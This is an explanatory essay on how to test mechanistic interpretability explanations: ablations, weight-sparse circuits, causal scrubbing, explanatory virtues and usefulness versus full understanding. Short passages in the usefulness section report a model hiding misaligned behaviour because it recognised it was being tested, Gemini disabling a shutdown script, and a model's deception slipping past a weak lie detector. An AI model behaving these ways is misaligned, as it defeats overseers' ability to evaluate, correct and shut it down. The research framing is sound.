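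Mean-ablating B may or may not reduce accuracy. Suppose the network computes the OR by adding the two heads' outputs and returning 1 if the sum is above a threshold. Normally the sum is 0 or 2. With B fixed at its mean of 0.5, the sum is 0.5 or 1.5. A threshold of 0.7 then gives 100% accuracy, while a threshold of 0.3 makes the output always 1 and gives 50%. The score depends on the threshold, even though both networks behave identically on every ordinary input.

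All the bad results occur because B also carries the answer. The tests the explanation passes either silence B or leave both heads working normally. Whether the explanation is wrong depends on its wording. "A can produce the output without B" is true, and removing B is the right way to test it. "Only A matters" also implies that the network would fail without A, which is false.

### Weight-sparse transformers

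*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar split between tests in circuits designed to be easy to understand. The OpenAI researchers trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

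The team wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that reached a target loss, usually 0.15, with every other node fixed at its mean over the training data. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from an ordinary model with a similar training loss. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Ablating the circuits' nodes severely damaged performance, so they passed both the test of removing everything else and the test of removing the circuit itself.

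The explanations did not pass full causal scrubbing. Gao and colleagues tested whether values that an explanation treats as equivalent were interchangeable by forcing every node to take one of two values. This worked for some tasks but not others. Failure doesn't always count against the explanation, because some nodes have more than two meaningful values. One node in a bracket-counting circuit has three levels, for text outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list.

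In early experiments, the team also found it much harder to get good results when it set nodes outside the circuit to their values from other training texts than when it set them to their mean values.

They defend mean ablation against Redwood Research's objections. They argue that putting the network in an unnatural state matters only if the circuit depends on the supposedly irrelevant nodes, in which case it should hurt performance much more often than help it. A mean could also hide a node's role by removing variation that the network uses, so they check that the network fails without the circuit.

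That last check would work on the two-head network. With a threshold of 0.7, fixing B at its mean makes "only A matters" look perfect, but fixing A at its mean also does no harm, so A fails the check. With a threshold of 0.3, the explanation already fails when B is fixed at its mean.

Gao and colleagues also note that replacement values from another prompt can make a test easier to pass than mean values do. One of their tasks is to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. The prompts come in pairs that share a variable name, so swapping activations within a pair leaves the name unchanged, and the test doesn't detect the part of the circuit that copies it. The same problem arises in the two-head network. If B's replacement value always comes from an input with the same first bit, nothing changes and the explanation scores 100%. To interpret a resampling test, a grader therefore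 needs to know where the replacement values came from.

### Circuits that do a task differently from the model

The defence is weaker when the same ablation is used to choose the circuit and to grade it. An arbitrary unnatural state will usually hurt performance, but a search tries a huge number of states and keeps one that helps.

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment on two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits, and these looked interpretable. But the search could also find a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to predict "when" after "when rita went to the woods," and "is" after the same phrase about a man. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy. The sensible version, predicting "she" or "he", needed about 10, so the nonsense circuit's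 larger size gave some warning that its high accuracy did not.

Some circuits also did the real tasks differently from the full model. One head in the model attended strongly to the name to choose the pronoun. In the circuit, the same head attended equally to every word, but the circuit still gave the right answer because the remaining nodes were active almost only on names. Another node distinguished questions from statements in the circuit but not in the model.

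Held-out inputs exposed the most serious failure. In prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", the next word should be "him", to match the first name. The search used only prompts whose two names had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The two rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. On those prompts, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, compared with 0.89 on opposite-gender prompts. Drori ran the search 100 times and kept the 77 circuits with a low enough loss. Many of them gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, so they must have used the wrong rule.

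Drori mostly used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits, but acknowledges that mean ablation might have given more faithful ones, with around 100 more nodes for the pronoun task. The results show that a small circuit with a low loss and a readable diagram can still give a mistaken account of the model. Because of the choice of ablation, they don't show that OpenAI's own circuits are wrong.

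Part of the problem may be a rescaling step before the output. Ablating most of the network shrinks the final activations, and the rescaling enlarges them again, so a weak signal from a few nodes can decide the answer. Holding the scale at its original value made the circuits much larger. It also improved their performance on same-gender prompts in one model but worsened it in another.

A commenter on Drori's post suggested letting an adversary choose which nodes outside the circuit to ablate so as to do the most damage. This would catch a circuit that depends on ablating several important nodes whose effects cancel out, but not the error in the two-head network, where accuracy is 100% whether or not the adversary removes B.

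Tools that replace part of the network with something easier to read have a related weakness. A cross-layer transcoder imitates a model's MLPs with a set of sparse features, each of which can write to several later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tested one on a small logical network whose mechanism was known. The transcoder could rewrite a multi-step computation as a sum of one-step computations. Its outputs matched the network's, but an explanation based on it would get the order of the steps wrong.

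### Where tests have agreed

The best example of agreement between the criteria also comes from the weight-sparse models. Gao and colleagues studied how one of them predicts whether a list closes with one bracket or two. By their account, a channel detects opening brackets, an attention head averages this signal over the text so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list.

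A model that averages should make two kinds of mistake. Unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a simple list should raise the average and make the model close the list twice. A very long nested list should dilute the average and make the model close the list only once. Both predictions were correct for the unablated model. The second failure also closely followed the strength of the channel that was supposed to hold the average.

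This agreement is strong evidence because the two tests could have gone wrong for different reasons. The circuit might have scored well only because of how the team ablated the other nodes, but the ablation method could not have made the full model fail on a misleading comment. That failure is also harder to guess without the explanation than the failure on long lists. Anyone might guess that a small model would make mistakes on a long list, and long lists also misled ordinary models of similar ability.

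Even this explanation is incomplete by a strict standard, because it leaves out a later layer that repeats and amplifies the averaged signal. The team removed the repetition by hand and scaled up the original signal to compensate. This seems a fair simplification, since they checked that the later signal was nearly a multiple of the earlier one. But someone who wanted to disable the behaviour would need to know about both layers.

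Tests have also agreed in other simple cases. In two compiled transformers, the correct circuits passed all three of Shi and colleagues' strict tests. Networks that fitted their explanation more closely tended to get tighter proofs, and ARC's account of its 10-parameter network predicted the measured error rate. These networks are all tiny, which may be why the explanations were good enough to pass.

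Agreement between two tests means less when both use the same technique. Geng and colleagues, for example, used resampling both to score circuits and to measure how well the circuits agreed with the full network. An explanation that passes five versions of an ablation test has weaker support than one that passes a single ablation test and correctly predicts an unfamiliar failure.

### What each test detects and misses

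| Test | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate everything outside the circuit | Missing parts that the circuit can't work without | Backups, errors that cancel, and a wrong account of what each part does |
| Ablate the circuit itself | Other routes to the same answer | Superfluous parts, and damage to something that many tasks share |
| Completeness over many subsets | Backups and combinations of omitted parts | Problems in subsets that nobody tried |
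| Minimality | Superfluous parts | Omitted parts, and groups of parts that cancel out |
| Causal scrubbing | Information that the explanation wrongly ignores | Vague claims, and errors that cancel in the average |
| Interchange interventions | A variable in the wrong place or with the wrong effect | A mapping flexible enough to do the computation itself |
| Prediction on held-out inputs | Explanations that fit only the original examples | A different mechanism with the same outputs |
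| Prediction of a new intervention | Wrong causal roles, and backups | Errors that only some other intervention would reveal |
| Surprise accounting, proofs and estimates | Lookup tables, and behaviour left unexplained | The value of partial explanations that work only in combination |
| Random and rival explanations | Scores that almost any explanation would get | Better rivals that nobody has proposed |
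| Networks with a known mechanism | Faults in the test itself | Faults that appear only in ordinary networks |

No criterion makes the others unnecessary, but some pairs work well together. In the two-head network, two sets of runs are enough to reveal the error, one with everything outside the circuit ablated and one with the circuit itself ablated.

### The explanatory virtues framework

When two explanations get similar test results, a grader needs some other reason to prefer one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, look for such reasons in the philosophy of science. They cite two research teams whose explanations of how the same model performs an algorithmic task seemed valid but contradicted each other.

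Ayonrinde and Jaburi's framework starts with four conditions that any mechanistic explanation must meet. It must be about the network itself, refer to things that exist in it, give a step-by-step causal chain, and make predictions that could turn out false. Researchers can then compare explanations that meet these conditions by their "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take these virtues from four accounts of explanation.

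The Bayesian account values an explanation that gives the observed data a high probability (accuracy) and makes narrow, risky predictions (precision). It also values co-explanation, which is how much better an explanation accounts for the observations together than one at a time:

co-explanation = log [P(all the data | E) / Π P(each observation | E)]

where E is the explanation and Π means multiplying the separate probabilities. The two-head network can illustrate this. Suppose someone knows that A copies the first bit, and that B either always copies it or always negates it, with equal odds. On each of the four inputs that start with 0, the chance of a correct output is 1/2. Taken separately, these chances multiply to 1/16. But a single fact about B decides all four cases, so the probability that they are all correct is 1/2. The ratio is 8, which is 3 bits of co-explanation. Treating B as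 a fresh coin toss on every input would give none.

The criteria of consistency, simplicity and fruitfulness come from the philosopher Thomas Kuhn. An explanation is fruitful if it succeeds on data that nobody had when they made it. Simplicity can be measured by the number of things the explanation refers to, the number of bits needed to state it, or the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures can rank explanations differently.

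The physicist David Deutsch adds that a good explanation should be hard to vary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define this as being at a local maximum of

log P(the data | E) − k(E)

where k is the explanation's complexity. No small edit should improve the fit by more than it adds in complexity. "Only A matters" fails this test. Measured in bits, its value is −4 − 1, or −5, and adding the fact about B raises it to 0 − 2, or −2. If complexity is measured as it is in surprise accounting, this quantity is simply the total surprise with a minus sign. The last account values explanations that appeal to general laws, in this case laws about neural networks.

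Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues for choosing between explanations. They show why accuracy isn't enough with an extreme example, a full record of every calculation a network performs on an input. This record is accurate, consistent and causal, and it makes testable predictions, but it is a bad explanation because it compresses nothing and predicts nothing new.

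They then rate four methods by how much weight each gives to the virtues. Compact proofs do well because they reward both accuracy and brevity. Circuit research does well on causality and testability but badly on connecting its findings, because researchers usually study one circuit at a time and seldom ask whether two tasks share components or which general principles would predict a particular circuit. They also rate circuit methods low on fruitfulness, though the bracket-counting predictions show that a circuit explanation can be fruitful.

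The framework is more useful for finding what a grader has neglected than for deciding close cases. Its formulas require an explanation to assign probabilities to data, which most circuit diagrams don't do. The ratings are judgements, and the framework has no weights for combining them when one explanation is simpler and another is more accurate. Barez and colleagues describe proposals like this one as still largely conceptual.

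### Usefulness or full understanding

Some researchers would rather judge an explanation by what people can do with it. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up on completely reverse-engineering networks. Nanda and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that researchers fool themselves easily and should measure progress with "proxy tasks", objective tasks on today's models that stand in for the real goal.

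They draw this lesson from their own work on sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024, the team measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder reconstructed activations with few active features. The scores improved, but no one knew how small the error had to be. They learned more from practical tasks. For example, they had predicted that classifiers built on sparse features would handle unfamiliar data better, but this was mostly false. The features were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as a hidden goal.

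One of their examples of a useful result is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had fallen to 0%, partly because it recognised it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better here than the simpler method of finding a direction, despite the effort researchers had put into them.

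A usefulness test should compare the results people get with an explanation to the best results anyone can get without it. A DeepMind team once investigated why Gemini sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning, suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority, and clarified the prompt. The model then always complied. Even a correct explanation of its internal mechanism would have added little for this purpose.

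Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse models, defends the more ambitious goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). He compares it to using a debugger instead of adding print statements to a program, because both can reveal several false assumptions at once. A method that works for unknown reasons may also stop working without warning when models change.

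Gao concedes that nobody has a watertight definition of full understanding. The best measures include testing whether the model still performs as well when its real activations are replaced with those an explanation predicts, or when causal scrubbing is applied to a circuit. Gao says every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of such tests, so researchers have to use weaker ones and make them stricter over time. This creates a bad incentive, because a new result on a stricter test looks no more impressive than older ones.

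In a comment on Gao's post, a reader argued that full understanding is unattainable because answering a question about a network with certainty requires showing that no hidden structure anywhere in it changes the answer. Backup components and components that work against the right answer make this hard in practice as well as in theory.

An explanation can be useful without being true, or vice versa. "Only A matters" works well for predicting the two-head network's output but not for switching the copying off. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the presence of certain heads helped predict which rule a model would follow, even though many of those heads interfered with the rule. A proxy task can also reward the wrong thing. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when the model writes "I should lie now", which could do well on a benchmark but miss real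 deception.

The two camps disagree more about goals than about tests. Nanda and colleagues accept a falsifiable prediction about a network's internals as a proxy task, as long as understanding the phenomenon serves a worthwhile goal, and the bracket-counting predictions are tests of this kind. Usefulness is a good test of whether an explanation suits a stated purpose, but it is weak evidence that the mechanism is right unless a wrong account would have failed the same task.

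### Which tests to run first

*What's your Use Case?* (2023) proposes dividing the goal of explaining a model into separate causal claims and evaluating each with its own method. A grader can apply this approach by first running the test most likely to reveal the most serious error.

| Purpose | Run first | Run next |
|---|---|---|
| Predict behaviour on new inputs | Predictions on a different kind of input, compared with a no-explanation baseline | A search for the worst cases |
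| Switch off or change a behaviour | Ablate the circuit, and measure the effect on other tasks | Ablate subsets to look for backups |
| Find the parts that can produce a behaviour | Ablate everything else, with means and with resampled values | Random circuits, and new searches on fresh prompts |
| Show that the network uses a particular algorithm | Interchange interventions with a simple mapping, repeated on an untrained network | Causal scrubbing, and inputs on which rival algorithms disagree |
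| Label a neuron or feature | Check examples that fit the label and examples that activate the neuron | Intervene to see whether the model uses it |
| Estimate how often the network fails | Compare a mechanistic estimate with sampling that uses the same computation | A proof, if the network is small enough |

Whatever the explanation is for, it makes sense to start with tests that take little compute and could rule it out. If ablating a circuit has no effect on a behaviour, someone who wants to switch that behaviour off doesn't need to use hundreds of GPU-hours measuring how stable the circuit is.

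Barez and colleagues recommend that every evaluation check five things: whether importance scores match the measured effects of interventions, how much of the behaviour the explanation covers, whether the findings survive changes such as new random seeds, whether the parts are necessary and sufficient for the behaviour and specific to it, and whether people can use the explanation. They acknowledge that this takes a lot of resources, that their pass marks may be arbitrary, and that studies with people are slow.

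*Mechanistic Validity*, an online framework from 2026, also calls for a pattern of evidence instead of a single score, and considers a claim only as strong as its weakest area. That rule is sensible if the claim depends on all of the areas. But one of the criteria is whether a finding carries over to other kinds of network, and a claim about GPT-2 small alone shouldn't lose marks for lacking that evidence.

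### What to report

A grader should report the exact claim, the inputs it covers, and the raw scores for the full network, the circuit and the baseline. The report should give the replacement values used in the ablation, where they came from, and whether the same ablation was used to find the circuit. It should also include the worst cases, the number of searches and explanations tried, any parts simplified by hand, and every test the explanation failed.

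Definitions need stating too, because the same word can have opposite scales. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* gives a perfect circuit a completeness of 0, while for Barez and colleagues, high completeness is good. Their necessity and sufficiency scores also depend on the ablation:

necessity = 1 − (score without the circuit / full score)

sufficiency = score of the circuit alone / full score

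For the explanation "only A matters", zero ablation gives a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 0, while resampling gives a sufficiency of 0.75 and a necessity of 0.25. These formulas don't correct for guessing, so a circuit that always output 0 would still have a sufficiency of 0.5.

A good report on the two-head network could be very short. Head A reproduces the output when B is set to zero, but accuracy falls to 75% when B takes its value from a random input. Removing A from the full network changes nothing, because B also copies the first bit. The evidence supports "either head is enough" and rules out "only A matters".
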